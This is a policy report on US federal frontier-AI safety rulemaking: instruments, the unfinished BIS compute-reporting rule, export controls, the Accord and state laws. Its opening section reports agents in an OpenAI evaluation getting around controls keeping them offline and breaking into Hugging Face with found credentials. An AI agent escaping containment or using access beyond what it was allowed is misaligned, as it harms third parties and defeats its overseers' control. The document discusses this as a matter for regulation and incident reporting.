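# Federal safety rules for frontier AI in the United States: what they could contain and why they come late or stay unpublished

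## Who can make federal AI safety rules, and by what means

Federal AI safety rules are the requirements and requests that the US government makes of companies building the most capable AI systems. The American lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) pointed out that no single federal statute covers the subject. Since 2023 two presidents, the Commerce Department and members of Congress have tried a reporting rule, limits on state laws, voluntary testing, a signed accord with companies and a series of bills. As of December 4, 2026, none of these efforts has left a binding, published safety rule in force for every developer.

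A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. The term has no fixed legal meaning because each law or order sets its own threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (the 2023 order) based its threshold on the amount of computation used in training. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 (the June 2026 order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its threshold on skill at cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one that falls under the order. Developers can calculate their own training computation but cannot run classified tests on their own, and Slaughter and May's interviewees warned that developers may know little about where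 the threshold lies.

Rules for these models address three dangers. A model can help an attacker break into computers by finding and exploiting software flaws. It can also help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. And an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, can act outside the limits its developer set, which people in the field call loss of control. In July 2026, one incident involved both a cyberattack and a loss of control. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, in a sealed-off environment and with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, starting on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they used login credentials they had found online to break into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and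 datasets. OpenAI had not intended any of this; the agents were trying to solve the test problems. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and told the public on July 21.

Much of the public record here is OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype, comparable in scale to the company's GPT‑5.6 Sol according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI never meant to release it, so a rule requiring tests before release would probably have missed it. A duty to report incidents would have caught it, but only afterwards.

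### Four instruments, from strongest to weakest

Congress makes a statute by passing a bill that the President signs, or by overriding his veto. A statute can bind companies, federal agencies and the states, whose own laws it can displace (lawyers call this preemption). Congress sets the penalties and names the agency or court that applies them. A new president cannot cancel a statute. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down if it violates the Constitution. Statutes are hard to pass. *United States*, a survey of the emerging requirements by the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of which had become law by November 2026. One of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, was still changing that month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,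 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A federal agency can also bind companies, but only where a statute already gives it the power. The usual route is notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and publishes a final rule, which has the force of law. The agency investigates violations and seeks the penalties the statute allows, and a company that thinks the agency went too far can ask a court to set the rule aside. A later administration can repeal the rule, though it must normally go through the same procedure again and give reasons that a court will accept. In some fields agencies can move faster. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centers, as Lau and colleagues recorded. The department could draw on a broad export statute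 for chips, but no comparable statute exists for model safety.

An executive order is a president's binding written instruction to federal agencies, which the president enforces through his authority over officials. It cannot by itself impose duties on companies without support from a statute. President Trump's June 2026 order requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", gives nobody a right to sue under it, and bars officials from treating its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. So if officials miss a deadline in such an order, a company or citizen waiting for the result has little recourse. A successor can revoke the order with a signature, as President Trump did with the 2023 order in January 2025.

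A voluntary agreement has the least legal force. The main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies signed on September 29, 2026; "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The signatories promised internal controls, teams to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to read the results. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A signatory can leave, and a new administration can lose interest. On December 3 officials and the companies settled some dates, though in tentative wording. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

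A voluntary commitment still carries some legal risk for the company that makes it. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, and with their duties under state and local law.

### Powers that exist without a new AI statute

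Congress has passed several laws that apply to AI companies, though it wrote none of them to address model safety. Officials have used or threatened to use most of these laws since the start of 2026. Each gives the government some leverage over developers, but none is a secure legal basis for a general requirement to test models before release.

**The Defense Production Act.** Title I of this 1950 statute lets the President require a business to accept a federal contract and put it ahead of other work, and Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Neither title contains a safety standard for products, and using Title I to hold back an AI model's release would require a very broad reading of it. President Biden's reporting requirement relied on the act's separate power to collect information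 from industry, which lets the government make a company disclose what it is doing but not change it. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened in early 2026 to use the act to compel Anthropic's cooperation in a contract dispute. The administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the same week, according to Lawfare.

Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, and Congress has lately done so for months at a time. After the expiry date of September 30, 2025, Congress extended the act in November to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). By the summer of 2026, the expiry date was September 30. A draft of the next stopgap law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved it to December 11, 2026. The President signed that stopgap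 law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The final text seems to have included the extension, because he invoked the act for oil production on October 22, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, which would make it even harder to base a standing AI rule on it.

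**Export controls.** The Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals in the United States. On June 12, 2026, it applied this power to AI models already in use. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

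Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which presents only the company's side, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that the weakness behind it was minor. The statement also supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a transparent process for it. The department exempted selected partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

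The legal basis for the letter looks weak. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. A bill before Congress would grant the power over remote access that the letter already relied on. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Still, the letter took two widely used models offline within a day, which no other federal instrument has done. Export controls can cut off access quickly. They don't let officials order a test, an audit or a safety plan, although officials can bargain for these while a company waits for its license. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could proceed in a more orderly way by publishing the technical thresholds that worry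 it, so that every developer could see them.

**The Federal Trade Commission.** The FTC enforces a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as a product's safety. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The commission can go to court, and it can demand documents and testimony, which Baker Botts expects it to do in the investigation of AI companies it opened in 2026. It mostly acts on conduct that has already happened. It can act most easily against developers that have made detailed public promises, because a broken promise is easier to prove than an unfair practice, and it has little to enforce against developers that promise little.

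**Federal purchasing.** An agency can write safety conditions into its contracts, such as tests before delivery or prompt notice of incidents. These conditions bind only companies that want to sell to the government. The best-known use of this power so far has been against a company's safety limits. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use", as Lawfare reported, while Anthropic insisted that its model not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked the designation in August, finding that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), expected the government to appeal. A separate designation under another statute was still before a court in Washington. On September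 3 a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic remained designated, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Although the Pentagon can choose another supplier, the August ruling suggests that it cannot punish one for its opinions.

### Unfinished, late or unpublished

People who complain that federal AI rules are missing can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

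Sometimes an agency proposes a rule but never finalizes it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report on their most capable models. It never issued a final version, so no company had to comply, but the proposed text is still public.

The government sometimes acts late. In an example from outside AI policy, Congress let the Defense Production Act's expiry date of September 30, 2025 pass and extended the act only in November. During such a delay, nobody can be sure what the law will be, but everyone can read the result once the delay ends.

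Officials sometimes finish a document but don't publish it. The June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing models before release (the testing framework). An official confirmed that they completed it on time, by August 1, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On September 10 the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public can therefore learn less about the framework than about the reporting rule that the government abandoned. Developers who took part in the design can plan around the framework, but smaller rivals, state legislators and voters cannot unless someone obtains it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

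The main attempts, in order of date, are these.

| Date | Attempt | Instrument | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety commitments by leading AI companies to the Biden White House | Voluntary agreement | Created no legal duty |
| October 2023 | The 2023 order | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | Reporting rule for developers of frontier models | Agency rule | Commerce proposed it and never finished it |
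| July 2025 | Halt on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Statute | The Senate struck it out |
| December 2025 | Order directed against state AI laws (the December 2025 order) | Executive order | Signed; an order cannot itself displace state law |
| June 2, 2026 | The June 2026 order | Executive order | Signed; it set a 60-day deadline for the testing framework |
| June 12, 2026 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Existing statute | Commerce ended it on June 30 |
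| August 2026 | The testing framework | Voluntary scheme | Finished on time; still unpublished on September 10 |
| September 29, 2026 | The Accord | Voluntary agreement | Six companies signed; no formal enforcement |
| October 4, 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | White House task force | Held its first meeting in late October |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in Congress | Under revision; not law |
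| December 3, 2026 | First dates under the Accord | Voluntary agreement | Outside auditors due by December 31, minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |

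## The 2023 reporting rule that was never finished

The first attempt to put a standing legal duty on frontier developers began on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies, but section 4.2 concerned companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and using deception to escape human control, and a model still counted if it had safeguards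 against such uses.

To require these reports, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The survey came from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense industries. So some developers did have to report at least once. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, kept a public tracker of the order and noted that Commerce had not revealed which companies had to answer.

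A standing rule would require companies to report without being asked and to keep their reports current, whereas with a survey Commerce has to know whom to ask, and the answers soon go out of date.

### What the proposal required

BIS announced its proposed rule on September 9, 2024, and the text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. Either of two activities would trigger the duty to report, including when a company only planned it within the next six months:

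- a training run that uses more than 10^26 computational operations (elementary steps such as an addition or a multiplication);
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster whose machines share network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second.

The interim cluster threshold in the 2023 order had set a lower link speed, 100 gigabits per second, but counted only machines in a single data center. BIS dropped the single-site condition, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading its machines over several buildings. The order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

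The duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers.

Companies would notify BIS by email four times a year, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. A developer planning a large training run for September would have to report it by April 15, because the April notice would cover everything planned until October 15. BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company that stopped this work would still have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

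The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them against sabotage and theft. They also had to cover who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. BIS could ask for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

Because the rule only required reporting, BIS could not have used it to order a further test, set a minimum level of security or hold back a release. But the duty to report began with training, whether or not the model was released, so it could have covered an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in if the training run was large enough.

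Even if the rule had been finished, only officials would have learned much about particular models from the reports. The Defense Production Act bars the government from disclosing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense, so the public would still have had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

BIS expected the burden to be light. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The computing threshold was higher than the training computation of "all or virtually all models in use", so BIS was mostly preparing for models that did not yet exist.

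### From a draft to a binding rule

Commerce got as far as the public comments in the notice-and-comment procedure, which also includes drafting and White House review before a proposal appears.

In the drafting stage, an agency writes the text, explains its legal authority and estimates the costs. BIS had to consider, for instance, whether the rule would burden small businesses. Because it concluded that only well-resourced technology companies could afford so much computing power, it did not have to do a longer analysis.

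If the rule is significant, it next goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews drafts and circulates them among other agencies. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on federal procedure, found that these reviews took 50 days on average between 1994 and 2011. The limit is 90 days, but officials can extend it. The study listed rules that had been under review for more than a year. Some drafts never get past this stage, such as a rule that would have required US approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, which Commerce withdrew in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). The White House's notice of the withdrawal gave no reason.

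BIS took comments on the proposal for 30 days, until October 11, 2024, and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and how it should store such sensitive data. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, asked how the government would protect the reports from foreign hackers, given the recent Chinese intrusions known as Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel through which company employees and outsiders could report too. Without such a channel, BIS would have depended mostly on each company's description of itself.

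The agency then has to respond to the comments when it issues the final rule, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). The White House also reviews a significant rule a second time, in its final form. For exports, BIS could use a quicker interim rule, and it issued one on AI in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* says the rule created an export control on models with private weights that were trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS therefore put this computing threshold into a rule on exports before the change of government, but not into one on safety reports.

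A finished reporting rule would have had an obvious weak point in court, its reliance on the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, argued that the 2023 order stretched the act too far, citing its limited definition of national defense and earlier presidents' use of it for tangible problems of supply and production. BIS had a reasonable answer for part of the rule. Makers of military equipment already build AI into their products, so the government has a defense interest in whether the underlying models are reliable and secure. The connection is weaker for a developer that sells only to consumers, and a judge might have asked why such a developer should report every quarter for as long as it trained large models. Commerce never finished the rule, so no court had to decide whether the act authorized it.

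Lawsuits over rules are common, though the usual figures are old and may be unreliable. The law article *Ossification's Demise* traced the often-repeated claim that opponents challenge 80 percent of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules to an assertion by a former head of the agency. It also mentioned studies in which courts struck down 30 to 50 percent of the agency rules they reviewed.

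### How long rules take

Estimates of how long the whole rulemaking process takes depend on which rules researchers choose and when they start counting. In a 2009 report, GAO found that 16 rules it studied in detail took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The consumer group Public Citizen studied economically significant rules, which have large effects on the economy, and counted from a rule's first listing in an agency's published agenda. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) gives the average as about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reported that such rules took 4.4 years when agencies first published an advance notice asking for ideas.

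*What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave a much shorter median of 13 months, which includes some rules that agencies issued without a proposal stage. It concluded that long delays are a problem at particular agencies. The most extreme was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose four rules in the period took an average of ten years from proposal to completion.

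The reporting rule was fairly simple. It would have covered few companies and would not have required them to buy equipment, so it probably needed less time than the longest of these averages, but it still wasn't finished in time.

| Date | Event | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs the 2023 order | 0 |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS sends its mandatory survey | 88 |
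| September 11, 2024 | The proposed rule appears in the Federal Register | 317 |
| October 11, 2024 | The comment period ends | 347 |
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | 448 |

Commerce took 317 days after the order to propose the rule. That left 131 days before the revocation, only 101 of them after the comment period ended. If the Cato Institute's median runs from proposal to completion, an agency working at that pace would have had to propose the rule by about December 20, 2023, only 51 days after the order, to finish before the change of president. BIS could have improved its chances by publishing a proposal alongside the January survey, but it would still have had to work somewhat faster than the median agency.

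The order required Commerce to start collecting reports within 90 days, which the survey arguably did. It also required Commerce to define the technical thresholds, but set no deadline for that or for a final rule. Officials could therefore claim to be on schedule while the standing rule was still a proposal.

President Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place. BIS had also cited the act itself and an older order that delegates the President's powers under it, so the new administration could have tried to finish the rule on that basis. Instead, on January 23, 2025, the President signed a new order directing officials to review existing AI policies and change or revoke those that hold back innovation, according to Holland & Knight's (2025) summary. If Commerce had finished the rule in time, repealing it would normally have required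 another round of notice and comment.

### Counting computation

The proposal used computation to decide who had to report. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run in advance as about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes a prediction, and about four more occur when the training software works out how to adjust the model. BIS's counting rule fits the formula because it treated a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

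Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The run is just over the threshold, so the developer must report it. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of exactly 10^20 operations per second, running at an assumed 40 percent of that maximum, would take about 35 days to complete it. The two thresholds are therefore roughly consistent, because the smallest reportable cluster could complete a reportable training run in about a month.

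Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient within a year. A second developer could then build an equally capable model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 40 percent of the threshold, and would not have to report the training run. After another year of such progress, about 1.3 × 10^25 operations would be enough. The second developer would still have to report if it acquired a large enough cluster of its own, but a developer that rented its computing power might never have to contact BIS.

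The case for a computing threshold is mostly practical. Before training starts, nobody can test what a model will do, but its developer knows roughly how much computation the training will use. Officials can therefore hear about a model months before it exists. The rule can cover a developer without requiring it to admit that its model is dangerous, and a small company can see at once that the rule does not apply to it. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold picks out companies that can afford the cost of reporting.

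In her response to BIS, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to computing thresholds (Omaar 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). Apart from gains in efficiency, the main problem is that these thresholds measure the computation used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. The 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, since a small specialized model can be dangerous in its own field. The thresholds also leave out computation used after training, when a model may solve harder problems by working on them for longer.

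The proposal also didn't make clear whether a developer had to add together the computation used in different stages of training. The order's interim threshold applied to the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposal applied to "any AI model training run". BIS defined training to include later fine-tuning as well as the initial stage. A company with several stages, each just below 10^26 operations, could have argued that it had nothing to report.

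How much the efficiency problem matters depends on which models the government is worried about. The first company to reach a dangerous capability will probably use enough computation to cross a fixed threshold. Companies that reach the same capability later, with less computation, may fall below it. The threshold is therefore much better for early warning of new capabilities than for tracking them once they have spread. Lowering it would cover some of these later models, but also more small developers and many harmless models. BIS also wrote the threshold into the regulation itself, so each change would normally have needed a new rulemaking.

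These faults seem tolerable in a reporting rule. If a harmless model had been included by mistake, its developer would have spent a few hundred hours on the work, and officials could have used the answers to decide where to set the threshold next. The threshold would be a poor basis for banning a model or declaring it safe. State legislators later put computing thresholds into their own AI laws, while the June 2026 order selects models by their ability in cyber operations.

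### The order's other deadlines

The Biden administration carried out much of the rest of the order. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counted 150 distinct requirements, most of them tasks for federal agencies. After 90 days, the White House reported that agencies had met all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI (2024) checked those 21 against public evidence other than the White House's fact sheets. It could confirm 11 and found another eight in progress.

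The gap was smaller after 180 days. The White House again claimed that every requirement had been met, this time 69 of them. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49, rated 11 as in progress and found no conclusive evidence for the other nine. Some of the unconfirmed work may well have been complete, since agencies can have security reasons for not publishing details. GAO examined a narrower group of 13 requirements on management and hiring, due by the end of March 2024, and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

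In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had also met all of that month's deadlines, according to Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024). Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reported that by the order's first anniversary the White House was claiming more than one hundred actions, all on schedule. The Stanford team had last updated its ratings in June, so its tracker can't be used to check the anniversary figure.

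These totals are a poor measure of the duties placed on companies. Many of the completed tasks were reports, guidelines or appointments inside the government, and the order sometimes required only a first step. For example, Commerce had 90 days to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained powerful models. The White House counted that task as complete once a draft existed, but cloud companies had no duty to report until Commerce finalized the rule. The White House marked the survey of AI developers "implemented", while Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because full implementation would require Commerce to keep collecting and evaluating reports. The tracker also recorded resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress.

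President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, although Axios had suggested in July 2024 that a new administration would find it much harder to repeal once agencies had finished most of the tasks.

### The AI Action Plan

President Trump's order of January 23, 2025, gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days, until July 22, to submit a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The administration announced the resulting AI Action Plan in July 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), so it came out at most nine days late. Commerce had taken 317 days to publish even a proposed version of its reporting rule.

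The plan was easier to finish partly because it did not bind any company. It recommended actions, such as creating a center in the Department of Homeland Security to share information about AI threats, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*. An agency can publish recommendations without answering comments or defending the text in court. The hard work of setting up the center, funding it or writing any rules could come later.

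The January 2024 survey also bound companies, yet BIS sent it out in 88 days. BIS could move that quickly because it already had the power to collect information and long experience of industrial surveys. The delay came from turning a one-time demand into a permanent regulation. The Action Plan also had better political timing, because its deadline fell in the first year of a presidency. Commerce published its proposal less than two months before a presidential election, and the decision on a final rule fell to an administration that opposed the order behind it.

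## Federal limits on state AI laws

While the federal reporting rule stalled, state legislatures passed their own safety laws, and since 2025 Congress and the White House have tried several times to displace them. Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for instance where a company cannot obey both laws, or where Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for the states. A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law if the agency acts within the powers Congress gave it.

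How a federal rule affects states depends on whether Congress makes it a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from demanding more than the federal rule does, while a floor lets them demand more but still requires companies to meet the federal rule.

Incident reports show the difference. California gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The deadline in New York is 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the clock starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. (Both states want a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

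Suppose a developer reasonably begins to suspect an incident at noon on March 1, 2027, and confirms it on March 6. New York's reporting deadline is noon on March 4. California's is March 21, if "discovering" the incident means confirming it.

- **A 15-day federal ceiling**, worded like California's rule, would stop New York from enforcing its deadline. The developer could wait until March 21, which is 17 days later. Five of those days come from the later start of the clock.
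- **A 15-day federal floor** would leave New York's deadline in place, because 72 hours is the stricter rule. The federal deadline would matter only in states that allow more time or require no report at all.

California's rule would stay the same in practice either way. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which forbids state rules without putting a federal rule in their place.

### What the states require

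California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reports that the bill would have required shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing and incident reports within 72 hours. Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure instead. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

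New York and Illinois largely followed California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum penalties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* had listed those as $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact such a law and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

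| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds | Same thresholds |
| What developers publish | A report with each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general |
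| Other main duties | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; protection for whistleblowers | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees for large developers | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; protection for whistleblowers; registration, fees and annual audits for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
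| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits and some other duties from January 1, 2028 |

A large developer's safety framework explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. In New York and Illinois a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer writes its own framework, so the states do not prescribe particular tests or a level of safety. But the developer must follow its framework, and New York can fine it for failing to.

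The computing threshold comes from the Commerce Department's unfinished rule, but New York and Illinois closed a gap in it by counting fine-tuning and other later training together with the original run.

The state reporting rules still have large gaps. Under the New York law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report a similar incident only if it fitted another category. One such category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a test of hacking skill is such a test.

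The public will not see the incident reports either, since all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. California will start publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

Two California measures of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern AI auditors. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Such rules matter because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

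### The moratorium of 2025

In the spring of 2025, before any of these laws existed, House Republicans made the first serious attempt to stop the states by putting a ten-year halt on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Senate was using a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to budget matters, so senators made the halt a condition of federal broadband money. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up that money.

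It was unclear how much money a state would lose. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, interpreted the revised text as covering far more than $500 million in new funds, and probably the whole $42.5 billion broadband program. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then co-sponsored a compromise amendment that would have shortened the moratorium to five years. She later opposed the amendment because it would have stopped states from protecting their citizens before Congress passed federal protections for children and privacy.

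On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, which cites The Washington Post. State lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had opposed it, as had consumer groups. Some senators who voted to remove it may still have supported preemption. Blackburn said that states should be free to act until Congress passed preemptive laws of its own, and a senator who wanted one national standard could still object to having no standard for ten years.

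### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. Because an executive order cannot displace state law, he gave federal agencies tasks that might weaken state AI laws through lawsuits, pressure on states over broadband funding, and a new interpretation of an existing federal statute. He also asked his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress.

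| Task | Due | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department group to sue over state AI laws | January 10, 2026 (30 days) | January 9, 2026 | None; one day early |
| Commerce Department list of burdensome state laws | March 11, 2026 (90 days) | No confirmed date | Unconfirmed |
| FTC statement on how its statute applies to AI | March 11, 2026 (90 days) | No confirmed date | Unconfirmed |
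| Recommendations for a federal statute | No deadline | March 20, 2026 | Not applicable |

If either of the two documents due on March 11 was still missing on December 4, 2026, it was 268 days late. The task the administration finished early was also the easiest, because the Attorney General could create a group of lawyers with an internal memorandum, without deciding which laws were unlawful.

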